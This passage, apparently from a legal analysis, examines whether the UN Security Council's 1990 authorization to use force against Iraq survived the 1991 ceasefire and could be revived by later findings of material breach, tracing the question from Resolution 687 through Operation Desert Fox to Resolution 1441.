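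### Resolution 687: the terms of the formal ceasefire

The Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba again opposed and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. China and India voted in favour this time. The resolution has 34 operative paragraphs, and the dispute turns mainly on these:

- **Paragraph 1.** The Council affirms thirteen earlier resolutions, including 678 and 686, "except as expressly changed below to achieve the goals" of the new one, "including a formal cease-fire".
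- **Paragraph 4.** The Council guarantees the border between Iraq and Kuwait and undertakes to take all necessary measures to that end, as appropriate.
- **Paragraphs 8 to 13.** Iraq must accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of its chemical and biological weapons and of its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It must undertake not to acquire such weapons again, give up any effort to obtain nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors from a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
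- **Paragraph 33.** A formal ceasefire takes effect once Iraq officially notifies the Secretary-General and the Council that it accepts these terms.
- **Paragraph 34.** The Council keeps the matter on its agenda and undertakes to take "such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution and secure peace in the area.

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 687 is the strongest textual support for the view that the ceasefire suspended the permission to use force rather than ending it. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, a memorandum of 23 October 2002 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, relies on this paragraph to conclude that the permission continued after the ceasefire, because the Council affirmed Resolution 678 and did not expressly change it.

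Lobel and Ratner answer by comparing the two resolutions. In March the Council affirmed that its earlier resolutions "continue to have full force and effect". In April it dropped those words and listed a formal ceasefire among the goals for which it was changing the earlier resolutions. Lobel and Ratner therefore treat the ceasefire itself as the express change. Fry finds this reading too generous because the only express changes he finds are to parts of the trade embargo in Resolution 661, which the Council relaxed for food and essential civilian supplies.

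Both sides have to read something into paragraph 1, because the Council did not write that it was suspending or ending the permission. The ceasefire must have affected the permission somehow. If the Council had left Resolution 678 unchanged, coalition states could have gone on bombing Iraq the day after the ceasefire, and nobody claims that they could.

The drafting of paragraph 4 is evidence against suspension. The first American draft would have authorized coalition states "to use all necessary means" to guarantee the border. Other members thought this went too far, and in the final text the Council itself undertook to act. India's representative told the meeting that the paragraph "does not confer authority on any country" to act alone under earlier resolutions. He added that, as the sponsors had explained, the Council would meet if anyone threatened or violated the border. The Soviet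 representative agreed, and no sponsor contradicted India. Britain, one of the sponsors, described the paragraph as a guarantee by the Council to step in.

India was talking about the border, not about weapons inspections. It would be strange, however, if states needed a new Council decision to enforce the border, the original subject of the war, but could enforce the new disarmament terms without one. (If Iraq attacked Kuwait again, states could help Kuwait under the separate right of self-defence.)

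The rejected drafts are weaker evidence than they appear, because Washington could say that it gave up the wording as unnecessary while Resolution 678 survived. In March, members had also rejected wording about resuming combat operations, but they kept the permission valid through paragraph 4 of Resolution 686. In April, no similar sentence replaced the rejected wording.

Even if the permission to use force survived the ceasefire, it may not have covered the disarmament duties in Resolution 687. None of the eleven resolutions listed in Resolution 678 required Iraq to give up weapons programmes. To enforce the new duties under the old permission, a state has to count Resolution 687 among the "subsequent relevant resolutions" that states could uphold by force, or rely on the aim of restoring "peace and security in the area". Mills and Trapp object that this would enlarge the permission, which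 amounts to granting a new one, and that the Council should have done so in equally clear words. They note that the Council did attach a consequence to non-compliance in paragraph 22, which required Iraq to meet its weapons obligations before sanctions would be lifted.

Under paragraph 33, the ceasefire began when Iraq accepted the terms, not when it had carried them out. Iraq wrote on 6 April that it had "no choice but to accept". Five days later the Council's president, Paul Noterdaeme of Belgium, confirmed that the conditions had been met and that the formal ceasefire was in effect. Resolution 686 had tied the permission's duration to the time Iraq needed to comply. Lobel and Ratner treat this change from compliance to acceptance as evidence that the permission ended in April. Iraq's acceptance would mean little if it could break its promises without losing the ceasefire, but that does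 not show who could decide that the ceasefire was over.

Paragraph 34 assigns further steps to the Council. Some American officials apparently based their threats of force in the summer of 1991 on this paragraph, but their reasoning is hard to follow because it does not mention action by states. The German lawyer Jochen Frowein read it as leaving implementation to the Council alone. Fry correctly objects that the word "only" does not appear, and the paragraph does not expressly revoke anything. Still, when the Council wanted states to act in 1990, it authorized "Member States" to do so.

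### The treaty and armistice analogies

The October 2002 memorandum is the fullest American account of why Iraq's violations could revive the permission to use force. The Justice Department wrote it for the White House while the Council was still negotiating what became Resolution 1441, and did not take that text into account. The memorandum begins by conceding that "[n]o clearly established rule of international law exists" on when a state may suspend a ceasefire that the Council has set by resolution. It also accepts that Resolution 687 is not a treaty, but considers it useful to treat the resolution like one.

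They then apply Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach. If a party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, a specially affected state may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the violator. Any other innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position under it.

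The argument runs as follows. Iraq, Kuwait, the United States and the other coalition members were the parties to the ceasefire. The inspections were essential to its purpose, so Iraq committed a material breach by obstructing them. Whether a breach has occurred is a matter of objective fact, which the United States may establish without a finding by the Council. It may then suspend the ceasefire without the other parties' consent, which allows it to use force again under Resolution 678.

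The argument depends mostly on its last step, because Article 60 can release a state from a promise to stop fighting but cannot give it a right to fight. The Charter still forbids the use of force, so the argument works only if the Council's permission still exists when the ceasefire no longer applies. The department's lawyers were cautious about the analogy too. In a footnote they declined to say whether suspending a Council resolution is generally a proper response to its breach. In another they acknowledged that violations of Council resolutions usually lead to court proceedings or diplomatic consequences, but they treated Iraq as different because the Council had both authorized force against it and established a ceasefire.

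The Justice Department gives four reasons for concluding that the permission survived the ceasefire. First, the Council reaffirmed Resolution 678 in both 1991 resolutions and again in 1994. Second, a ceasefire resembles an armistice, which pauses a war without ending it. Third, Iraq had not met the ceasefire terms, so peace and security had not returned to the area. Fourth, Resolution 678 had no time limit, unlike later authorizations for Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia. This last comparison adds little, because those three texts, written between 1993 and 1995, cannot show what the Council meant in 1990.

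The third reason has some support in the record. On 3 April 1991 the British representative said that the military action to free Kuwait was complete and that the Council now faced the harder task, "in the words of resolution 678", of restoring peace and security in the area. Britain evidently thought the resolution's second purpose was unfinished. But the representative described that task as following the military action, and he did not claim that states could pursue it by force.

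The armistice analogy draws on the Hague Regulations of 1907, a code of the laws of war. Article 36 describes an armistice as suspending military operations by agreement between the warring parties. Under Article 40, a serious violation by one side entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, whom the department's lawyers quote, considers the phrase "permanent cease-fire" a contradiction in terms because a ceasefire is by definition transitional. Yemen's delegate, though hostile to the coalition, made a similar point before the vote on Resolution 687, saying that the text offered only a ceasefire and that the state of war would continue.

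These rules come from a time when states were largely free to go to war. Mills and Trapp argue that the rules cannot govern a ceasefire adopted by the Security Council, because states no longer have a general right to go to war that a breach of the ceasefire could restore.

The armistice analogy would also permit too much. Article 36 lets either side end an armistice of unspecified length at any time if it gives the agreed warning, and the Justice Department concluded on that basis that the United States could resume the war at its discretion. By that reasoning, the United States could have lawfully attacked Iraq even if Iraq had disarmed completely. The Council can hardly have intended that when it set out detailed terms and asked Iraq to accept them.

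### Who was Iraq's counterpart?

The treaty analogy requires the United States to have been a party to the ceasefire. Ruth Wedgwood, an American international lawyer, made much of the case for this in a 1998 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. According to the Justice Department's summary, she pointed out that the coalition members, not the Council, had decided on the original battlefield ceasefire. She thought it reasonable to treat the terms of Resolution 687 as "self-executing", so that a coalition state could respond to a violation without asking the Council. She argued that a state may act in the same way when its neighbour violates a newly settled border or a demilitarized zone. She added that any force had to be necessary and proportionate.

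The wording of paragraph 33 supports her argument, because it establishes a ceasefire between Iraq on one side and, on the other, Kuwait and the "Member States cooperating with Kuwait in accordance with resolution 678 (1990)". The comparison with borders is weaker, because the sponsors had reportedly promised that the Council would meet first in exactly that case.

Mills and Trapp see the ceasefire as an arrangement between Iraq and the Council, which acted for Kuwait and the UN's members. The Council dictated the terms, and Iraq had to send its acceptance to the Secretary-General and the Council, not to the United States. If Mills and Trapp are right, an Iraqi violation breaches Iraq's duties to the Council, which decides how to respond, and the United States is not a party to the ceasefire. Lobel and Ratner accept that a material breach is an objective matter, but say this only means that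 a party's accusation can be tested against the facts, not that a third party can cancel a ceasefire when neither side to it has declared a breach.

If the coalition states were Iraq's counterpart in the ceasefire, each of them separately had the power to resume the war. Fry reproduces a list of 33 coalition members, including Bangladesh, Niger and Syria. Any one of these governments could have found Iraq in material breach and attacked it, even if the other 32 wanted to keep the ceasefire. The condition that states be "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" might have restrained them, but that would have given Kuwait a veto over the enforcement of Iraq's disarmament. Mills and Trapp find this result inexplicable and take it as a sign that the permission covered only Kuwait's liberation.

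The text supports Wedgwood on which states had to stop fighting each other. It gives much less support to the idea that these states could decide when to resume fighting, because the Council set the terms, received Iraq's answer and reserved the next steps for itself. In any case, the coalition's right to fight came from the Council, so a state able to withdraw from the ceasefire would still have needed the Council's authorization to remain in effect after the ceasefire.

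### Whether a lasting ceasefire ends a permission

Jules Lobel and Michael Ratner argue that an ambiguous permission to use force should be read narrowly unless there is clear evidence that the Council meant more, because the Charter favours peaceful settlement and Council control. Lobel taught law at the University of Pittsburgh, and Ratner worked at the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal advocacy group. Under their rule, a ceasefire designed to end the fighting for good also ends the permission, unless the Council provides otherwise, but a short pause in the fighting leaves it in place.

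Korea is their main precedent. The 1953 armistice was to remain in force until the two sides replaced it by agreement, and the American-led UN command later reported North Korean violations to the UN. In a passage that Fry quotes, they write that nobody would seriously claim that North Korea's flagrant violations of the armistice allowed states to bomb it in 1999 under the 1950 resolutions. They also warn about emergency powers without an end date, citing the national emergency that President Truman declared during the Korean War. It remained a basis for unrelated executive action for more than 25 years, until Congress ended such open-ended powers.

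Their rule is attractive as policy, but the Council had not adopted it in 1991, and a single armistice cannot establish it as law. The Korean armistice was also an agreement between military commanders, whereas the Council itself wrote the Iraqi ceasefire. Both sides can use this difference, because the Council neither expressly ended the permission in the ceasefire nor expressly preserved it, even though it had done so a month earlier.

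Mills and Trapp reach the same result with a shorter argument, because they think the permission had already served its purpose. If Iraq had withdrawn and complied by the January deadline, nobody could have attacked it under Resolution 678, even though it would have kept all its chemical weapons and missiles. They infer that the resolution never permitted states to use force to disarm Iraq. In their reading, states could free Kuwait and *thereby* restore peace in the area.

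One can answer that a condition for starting a war need not define everything the war may achieve. The Council could have been willing to leave Iraq armed if it complied, and still have allowed states to deal with the wider threat once it refused. Their second textual argument is weaker. Paragraph 6 of Resolution 687 links the departure of coalition troops from Iraq to the arrival of UN observers on the border, and they conclude that the permission to use force ended at that point. But the paragraph concerns the presence of troops, and a government can withdraw its army without losing a legal right to send it back.

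The better reading is still that the ceasefire terminated the permission. This explains why the Council kept the permission valid in March but included no such clause in April, why the ceasefire depended on acceptance, and why the Council undertook to enforce the terms itself. It also fits the votes of China and India, which had refused to support the interim extension but voted for Resolution 687. It is arguable that the permission was only suspended, because of the affirmation in paragraph 1 and the lack of an end date. This reading also appeared early, since by September 1991 Bush was telling Congress that the United States would act if necessary to implement Resolution 678. But it depends on three things the Council did not write: that the permission was suspended, what would revive it, and who could decide that this had happened. If the permission ended in April 1991, a later finding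 of material breach could not revive it, whatever the Council said in Resolution 1441.

### The theory that rests on Resolution 686

Fry argues that the permission never lapsed, which avoids the question of suspension. In Resolution 686, he says, the Council kept it valid until Iraq had met all eight demands and, under paragraph 7, notified the Council that it had done so. Iraq cancelled the annexation and took part in the ceasefire talks. But it offered to return only gold, banknotes, museum objects and civilian aircraft, and Kuwait replied that this was a fraction of what it had lost. Iraq wrote that it agreed to fulfil its obligations, but Fry found no later notice that it had fulfilled them.

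He adds that the Council did not repeal Resolution 686 in April. It affirmed that resolution in paragraph 1 of Resolution 687 and referred to it again in paragraph 6, on the withdrawal of coalition troops. Because he considers the words "remain valid" clear, he gives little weight to speeches in the Council that support a different reading. His theory has the advantage of resting on an express statement about force, without needing a treaty analogy or a finding of material breach.

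The view that the permission to use force lasted until Iraq complied is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. In Resolution 686, "the period required for Iraq to comply" most naturally means the time Iraq would need to carry out some fairly simple tasks, not twelve years of refusal. If the permission stayed valid throughout, the formal ceasefire in paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 changed nothing about what coalition states could lawfully do. India's delegate saw a difference at the time, and welcomed Resolution 687 as an improvement because it replaced an open-ended, conditional ceasefire with a formal one.

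The demands in Resolution 686 also match the aims of the 2003 invasion poorly. The demand about chemical and biological weapons covered Kuwait, adjacent waters and areas where coalition troops were temporarily present, not all of Iraq. Fry suggests that Iraq's later conduct could count as "provocative actions" against other states, a reading that the American lawyer Sean Murphy called untenable. Even if Iraq still owed Kuwait property, only a very broad reading of "all necessary means" would cover overthrowing Iraq's government to recover it. Fry himself calls it a mystery that neither the United States nor Britain relied on the "remain valid" clause in 2003.

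## 1991 to 2001: no-fly zones, missile strikes and the growth of the revival argument

Between the ceasefire of April 1991 and the end of 1998, the United States attacked targets in Iraq many times, often with Britain and at first with France. The Security Council adopted no new resolution authorizing these attacks, and for several of them the governments involved cited Resolution 678 instead. Those cases became the main precedents for the second claim of the revival argument, that a Council finding of material breach lifts the suspension of the 1990 permission to use force.

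### The no-fly zones

In March 1991 Iraqi troops crushed a Kurdish uprising in the north, and hundreds of thousands of civilians fled towards Turkey and Iran. On 5 April the Council adopted Resolution 688 in response, by ten votes to three, with China and India abstaining. The Council condemned the repression, demanded that Iraq end it and asked the Secretary-General to provide relief. It also found that the consequences, including the flow of refugees across borders, threatened peace and security in the region. But it did not invoke Chapter VII, and nothing in the text permits states to patrol Iraqi airspace.

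From 10 April, the United States, Britain and France nevertheless barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation that reported in 2016, almost all of the 400,000 refugees in the mountains along the Turkish border had gone home or moved to coalition camps by mid-July. In August 1992 the three governments added a southern zone below the 32nd parallel, after a UN rapporteur had told the Council that Iraq was persecuting the Shia there. Iraq never accepted either zone. Together they eventually covered about 60 per cent of the country and lasted until March 2003.

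Michael Wood told the Inquiry that the British government justified the zones by an exceptional right to avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. Britain did not claim that Resolution 678 authorized the zones. In 2000, Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, combined the humanitarian justification with the need to monitor the effect of Resolution 688. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General in 2003, still called humanitarian necessity the zones' "underlying justification" in the advice reproduced in The Guardian's *Full text Iraq legal advice* (2005), but he described the doctrine as controversial.

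American officials relied more on the Council's resolutions. The Justice Department described the zones as a way to monitor Iraq's compliance with the ceasefire terms and Resolution 688, and to discourage attacks on civilians. When President Clinton reported to Congress on strikes and an extension of the southern zone in 1996, he cited Resolutions 678, 687 and 688. Resolution 678 allowed states to use force to uphold "subsequent relevant resolutions". To enforce Resolution 688 on that basis, a state has to count 688 as one of them, although it concerns Iraq's treatment of its own people and not Kuwait.

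When Iraq fired on the patrols or threatened them, American and British aircraft attacked its missile sites and radars in self-defence. The British defence ministry argued that the crews could protect themselves because they were monitoring the zones lawfully. That argument holds only if the patrols were lawful, since a state may normally defend its own airspace.

The Iraq Inquiry's account of 2000 and 2001 quotes advice in which the British Attorney General called the legal basis for the zones "precarious" and said it could not justify strikes to punish Saddam Hussein or to keep neighbouring countries secure. France had by then withdrawn from both zones, leaving the northern one at the end of 1996 because it thought the humanitarian need had subsided. The zones accustomed other governments to seeing Western aircraft over Iraq, but they are poor precedents for the revival argument because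 one of the two states that continued to enforce them relied on a different legal theory.

### Resolution 707: a finding of material breach without an attack

Iraq began hiding weapons material soon after it accepted the ceasefire. It had kept components for making nuclear weapons, which inspectors photographed in June 1991. The government then secretly destroyed some of its banned material without keeping reliable records. In Resolution 707 of 15 August, the Council condemned Iraq's "serious violation" of its disarmament duties. It called this a material breach of the provisions of Resolution 687 "which established a cease-fire" and set the conditions for restoring peace and security in the region.

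This language helps the revival argument because the Council used the treaty-law term for a violation that may release the other side, and connected it with both the ceasefire and the second purpose of Resolution 678. But the Council did not mention force, and President Bush only threatened to act. According to Lobel and Ratner, the Council's president repeated the finding of material breach in statements of February and July 1992. No state used force to enforce the inspections until January 1993, seventeen months after Resolution 707. This early practice suggests that governments did not think a finding of material breach was enough to restart the war, or at least that none wanted to test whether it was.

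Lobel and Ratner interpret the same texts differently. The Council made the finding each time, and they take this as confirmation that individual states could not make it themselves.

### January 1993: the best precedent

In January 1993 Iraq refused to guarantee the safety of UN aircraft carrying weapons inspectors and the observers who watched the Kuwaiti border. Iraqis also crossed that border without permission, and Iraq failed to remove six police posts from the Kuwaiti side of the demilitarized zone. In the same weeks it moved anti-aircraft missiles into the southern no-fly zone.

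The Council reacted with two presidential statements, on 8 and 11 January. The Council's president issues such statements on behalf of all the members once they have agreed on the text, usually in private and without a vote. In these statements, the Council found Iraq in material breach of Resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution, and warned of serious consequences. On 13 January American, British and French aircraft bombed air-defence sites in southern Iraq. The next day Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, said that the forces that carried out the raid had a mandate from the Council under Resolution 678, and that Iraq had caused the raid by violating Resolution 687.

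Britain also relied on the idea that the Council could revive the 1990 authorization, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2016). The sequence of events fits that idea closely. The Council found a material breach and gave a warning, three permanent members then used limited force, and the UN Secretary-General publicly connected the attack to Resolution 678. His remark has some legal weight because the ICJ counts the later practice of UN organs, including the Secretariat he heads, among the aids to interpretation. It does not bind anyone, because the Charter gives him no power to authorize force or to settle what a resolution means.

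On 17 January the United States, acting alone, fired cruise missiles at a nuclear facility on the outskirts of Baghdad. Inspectors had already visited the site and removed some of its equipment, but Bush said Iraq could use the facility again for a weapons programme. He justified the strike as helping to achieve the goals of the disarmament resolutions. France, which had taken part in the first raid, said the American strike went beyond the UN's resolutions.

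Lobel and Ratner add that the Council's complaints concerned the border as well as the inspections. The Council's statement of 11 January recalled that the boundary was at the core of the conflict and that the Council had guaranteed it. They conclude that the raids do not show that obstructing inspectors would have been enough by itself. This is a fair limit on the precedent, though the statement of 8 January dealt with UN flights, including those that carried inspectors. The missiles in the no-fly zone make the precedent still harder to interpret, because they gave the three governments a separate reason to attack the sites they chose on 13 January.

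The United States attacked Iraq again that June, when Clinton ordered a cruise missile strike on the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service after investigators concluded that the service had tried to assassinate former President Bush in April. The United States justified the strike as self-defence, not as enforcement of the ceasefire, so it isn't evidence of how long the permission in Resolution 678 lasted.

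### Resolution 949: "in particular paragraph 2"

In October 1994 Iraq sent about 80,000 troops towards Kuwait, and the United States and Britain rushed forces there to deter an invasion. On 15 October the Council adopted Resolution 949, demanding that Iraq withdraw the troops and not build up its forces in the south again. The Council said it would hold Iraq fully responsible for the "serious consequences" of any failure to comply. Iraq pulled its troops back north of the 32nd parallel, and neither side attacked.

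In the first paragraph of Resolution 949's preamble, the Council reaffirmed its earlier resolutions, including 678 and "in particular paragraph 2", which contains the permission to use force. No other text from these years supports the revival argument as directly. If the permission had ended in April 1991, it is hard to see why the Council would single out that paragraph three and a half years later. The Justice Department cited the resolution as evidence that the permission was still in effect.

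Two facts support a more cautious reading. The Council put the reference in the preamble, which sets out background and reasons, rather than in an operative paragraph. It was also responding to a threat to Kuwait, the state Resolution 678 was adopted to rescue, while American and British troops were already on their way. A reader who thinks the permission covered only Kuwait's protection can accept everything the Council wrote in 1994. Resolution 949 is therefore good evidence that members thought Resolution 678 still had some force, but weaker evidence that states could use it to enforce weapons inspections.

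### The 1996 strikes

In August 1996 Iraqi forces attacked in the Kurdish north and stormed the city of Irbil, despite an American warning. In early September the United States fired cruise missiles at air-defence and command sites in southern Iraq, several hundred kilometres from the fighting. The United States and Britain also extended the southern no-fly zone north from the 32nd to the 33rd parallel. Clinton claimed authority under Resolutions 678, 687 and 688, among others, and said the strikes were meant to show Saddam that he must stop threatening international peace.

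The Council made no finding about Iraq's conduct in Irbil before the 1996 strikes, so they did not meet Britain's condition for reviving the authorization. The link to the 1991 ceasefire was also weak, because Resolution 687 deals with Kuwait, weapons and compensation, and Iraq was fighting inside its own territory. French pilots continued to patrol the south but refused to fly beyond the no-fly zone's old boundary. The strikes show how broadly the United States could interpret Resolution 678 when it did not have to wait for the Council.

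### How the Council stopped saying "material breach"

By this time the United States and Britain were trying to get the Council to declare a "material breach" by Iraq. They failed in June 1996, over blocked inspections, and again in November 1997. Lobel and Ratner argue that other members refused because they knew the two governments would use such a finding to justify using force. The Council instead used terms such as "clear violation" and "unacceptable".

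The crisis of 1997 began on 29 October, when Iraq demanded that the American members of UNSCOM, the UN's inspection commission, leave the country. The Council replied on 12 November with Resolution 1137. The resolution condemned Iraq's conduct, found a continuing threat to peace and security, banned travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed the inspectors, and expressed the Council's "firm intention to take further measures as may be required". The vote was unanimous, but the speeches recorded by the Iraq Inquiry show that members read the resolution differently. Russia's representative, Sergei Lavrov, said that the text ruled out using the Council's authority to justify force. France's representative said that it did not "encourage or justify any escalation". Britain's Stephen Gomersall warned that "further measures" would follow if Iraq continued its defiance, without saying who would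 take them. Russian diplomacy then persuaded Iraq to let the inspectors back.

A second confrontation, over access to Saddam's presidential sites, followed within weeks. The United States prepared a large bombing campaign and said that existing resolutions allowed it. Several members of the 1991 coalition, including Egypt, Syria and Pakistan, opposed an attack. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and obtained a written promise of access.

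The Council endorsed that agreement unanimously on 2 March in Resolution 1154, which Britain and Japan had sponsored. It warned Iraq that any violation would have the "severest consequences" and decided to keep the matter actively on its own agenda so that Iraq would carry out the terms. Members spent much of the meeting denying that the warning permitted states to attack:

- Brazil's representative, Celso Amorim, said that the sponsors had assured members they intended no automatic authorization, and that only the Council could decide whether the ceasefire still held.
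- Japan's representative, speaking for one of the sponsors, said that the warning was not meant to address "so-called automaticity".
- France and Russia both said that the text excluded automaticity, and Lavrov added that most members would not have accepted it.
- China's representative still had misgivings about "possible abuse of the draft resolution" after hearing the sponsors' explanations.

The American government took a different view. Thomas Pickering, who had helped to negotiate Resolution 678 and was now a senior State Department official, told reporters the next day that a material breach would end the ban on force created by the ceasefire. A department spokesman called the final wording less relevant than private discussions. But the sponsors had given their assurances to win votes, and other members repeated them in a public meeting. Under the ICJ's approach, an interpreter should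 examine such statements, and they make it very difficult to treat Resolution 1154 as permission to use force without a further decision.

### December 1998: Operation Desert Fox

On 31 October 1998 Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM. Five days later, in Resolution 1205, the Council unanimously condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. It did not use the term "material breach" or mention force, and the representatives of France, Russia, Sweden, Brazil and Kenya again stressed the Council's exclusive role. The United States was about to launch missiles in mid-November when Iraq promised to cooperate fully.

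Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported on 15 December that Iraq had not kept the promise and that his inspectors could not do their work. Annan gave the Council three options: conclude that there was no basis yet for the comprehensive review Iraq wanted, allow Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway. Members were discussing the reports on the evening of 16 December when American and British forces began bombing.

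The campaign, Operation Desert Fox, lasted seventy hours and hit about 100 targets with more than 400 cruise missiles and 200 aircraft strikes. The targets included 30 sites that Britain associated with banned weapons, 27 air-defence sites, 20 command and communications centres, 10 Republican Guard targets, six airfields and an oil refinery that Britain linked to sanctions-breaking. The British defence ministry estimated that the attack set back Iraq's missile programme by one to two years.

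The United States and Britain gave the Council similar justifications, with one important difference. Peter Burleigh, for the United States, wrote that the coalition was exercising the authority given in Resolution 678. He said that Iraq had committed "flagrant material breaches" and that the Council, having found similar conduct to be a material breach in the past, "need not state these conclusions on each occasion". Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, relied on a particular decision. He told the Council that in Resolution 1205 it had established a flagrant violation of the ceasefire conditions and had thereby "implicitly revived the authorisation to use force".

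Most members rejected or avoided this reasoning. Lavrov called the attack an unprovoked act of force and denied that the two governments could rely on an earlier Council mandate. China's representative said it violated the Charter. Sweden's said his country would have been ready to support military action as a last resort, but that the decision belonged to the Council, which now faced a fait accompli. Costa Rica and Kenya also objected. France deplored the events that had led to the strikes but did not call the strikes illegal, and Brazil, Gabon, Gambia and Portugal took similarly guarded positions. Lobel and Ratner count only Japan as speaking in support of the two governments, while the Iraq Inquiry adds Slovenia.

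Greenstock told the Inquiry that his use of Resolution 1205 had "seriously annoyed" his Russian counterpart, who had not intended the text to amount to a declaration of material breach. His candid account damages the British case. If Greenstock knew that a permanent member had voted for the wording on the understanding that it did not permit force, he could hardly claim that the Council as a whole had decided to revive the permission.

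### Who had to find the breach

During the 1990s, Britain's Law Officers, the government's most senior legal advisers, accepted the revival argument on the condition that the Council found that Iraq had breached the ceasefire. The best available statement of this position is a Foreign Office paper of March 2002. David Morrison, a critic of the war, quotes it at length in openDemocracy's *Was Britain's military action in Iraq legal?*. According to the paper, a violation that undermined the basis of the ceasefire could revive the permission to use force, but only the Council could judge whether Iraq had committed one, because the Council had proclaimed the ceasefire.

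The Foreign Office contrasted this with the American view that each state could assess the breach for itself, and said it knew of no other state that shared that view. The American position follows from the treaty analogy, while the British position leaves the Council in control of at least the first step towards renewed force.

Britain easily met its own condition in January 1993, when it acted after two findings of material breach. In early 1998, according to Lobel and Ratner, British diplomats pressed for another such finding and, once it became clear that the Council would refuse, argued that they did not need one. In December Britain returned to its condition but interpreted it loosely, treating "flagrant violation" as equivalent to "material breach". This reading is defensible if the substance of a finding matters more than its label, and a complete halt to inspections surely undermined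 the ceasefire terms. But Council members had deliberately withheld the term "material breach" because it could be used to justify force, and Britain was now using "flagrant violation" for that purpose.

The British condition also has a gap in its logic. It requires the Council to find a breach but lets individual states decide that force should follow, even if most members intended something milder when they voted. The Council would then have to avoid criticizing Iraq too strongly for fear of starting a war. Marc Weller, a Cambridge international lawyer whom the Inquiry quotes, thought that Desert Fox had made several states resolve not to be "lured again" into finding a breach that others might use to justify force.

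### Can practice change what a resolution means?

Even if the 1991 text is doubtful, supporters of the revival argument can argue that later conduct settled its meaning. The Vienna Convention requires treaty interpretation to take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning, and the ICJ allows a similar use of practice for Council resolutions. States used force under the revival theory in 1993 and 1998. The Council never condemned them, and it reaffirmed the 1990 authorization between those two uses of force.

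Some American lawyers had long argued that the Council can authorize force by acquiescence, meaning that it knowingly lets an action pass. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the State Department lawyers Abram Chayes and Leonard Meeker defended the American-led naval quarantine of Cuba partly on this basis. They thought a regional organization did not need the Council's approval in advance, and that later Council action could supply it. Anthony D'Amato, writing after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, called a demand for "unambiguous authorization" unrealistic. The Council had condemned the raid, but he thought its response was so mild that it amounted to covert support.

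The argument has some appeal as a description of diplomacy. Governments sometimes want a result that they cannot vote for in public, and an ambiguous text lets them tolerate it. Jane Stromseth, an American international lawyer, argued that Resolution 688 let China and others tolerate the relief operation in northern Iraq without formally authorizing it. Practice has also changed the Charter's voting rule on abstentions by permanent members. The ICJ accepted this change in its Namibia opinion because the Council had applied it consistently and UN members had generally accepted it.

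Lobel and Ratner reply that abstaining is different from failing to condemn an attack. A permanent member that abstains knows a resolution is before it and chooses to let it pass, whereas the Council may fail to condemn an attack for many reasons. When India seized the Portuguese territory of Goa in 1961, seven of the eleven members voted for a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal, but a Soviet veto defeated the draft. Nobody could sensibly read the Council's resulting silence as consent. In December 1998 the two states that had attacked Iraq could each have vetoed any criticism of themselves. The absence of a condemnation, or even of a draft, is therefore almost no evidence of what the other thirteen members thought.

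They also object that implied consent would relieve the Council of responsibility. Under the Charter, the Council is supposed to decide as a body whether to use force. If silence counted as permission, its members could let a war happen without answering for it. The second objection concerns how the Council ought to work, and a defender of acquiescence could reply that it has often worked otherwise. The first is harder to answer, because practice changes the meaning of a text only when it shows agreement.

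By that test, the record from 1991 to 1998 supports a limited version of the second claim. In January 1993 there was near agreement that states could respond with limited force after the Council had found a material breach and warned Iraq. The later refusals lend this some support, since members would have had less reason to avoid the phrase if they had thought it harmless. But a government may avoid a phrase because it expects others to misuse it, without accepting that the misuse would be lawful. By 1998 the practice no longer showed agreement. Russia and China rejected the theory outright, most other members said that the decision belonged to the Council, and the two governments that used force disagreed about who had to find the breach.

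A practice of short air strikes also cannot easily establish a right to invade a country and replace its government. The raids of 1993 took days. Desert Fox took less than a week, and its declared aim was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. When the Conservative leader, William Hague, pressed the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to make Saddam's removal an objective, Blair told Parliament that this could not be the aim of the operation. It would take hundreds of thousands of ground troops, he said, "even if there were legal authority to do so".

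After Desert Fox, the revival argument also lacked a recent Council finding to support it. The inspectors had withdrawn before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return. The Council was too divided to respond to new violations as it had in 1991 or 1993. The Foreign Office paper of March 2002 conceded that the British interpretation of Resolution 1205 had been "controversial anyway", and that relying on it more than three years later was unlikely to win any support. Morrison finds this puzzling, because if Iraq was in breach in 1998 and had admitted no inspectors since, it was presumably still in breach. The explanation is probably political. Britain could present each earlier attack as enforcing the Council's will because it had followed soon after a Council decision, but by 2001 Britain had no such decision to cite.

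## 2002: Resolution 1441 and the ambiguity its authors accepted

On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly to confront Iraq's refusal to disarm and warned that the UN would otherwise become irrelevant. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in material breach of its obligations, which gave supporters of the revival argument the recent finding they had lacked since Operation Desert Fox. It also gave Iraq a last chance to comply, but did not state what governments could do if Iraq did not.

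Inspectors could have returned without a new resolution. The Council had created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), later headed by Hans Blix, to replace UNSCOM in 1999, and Iraq agreed in principle on 16 September 2002 to readmit inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, Washington and London thought the 1999 rules were too weak to disarm Iraq and wanted to keep up the pressure on it.

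### How the express permission disappeared

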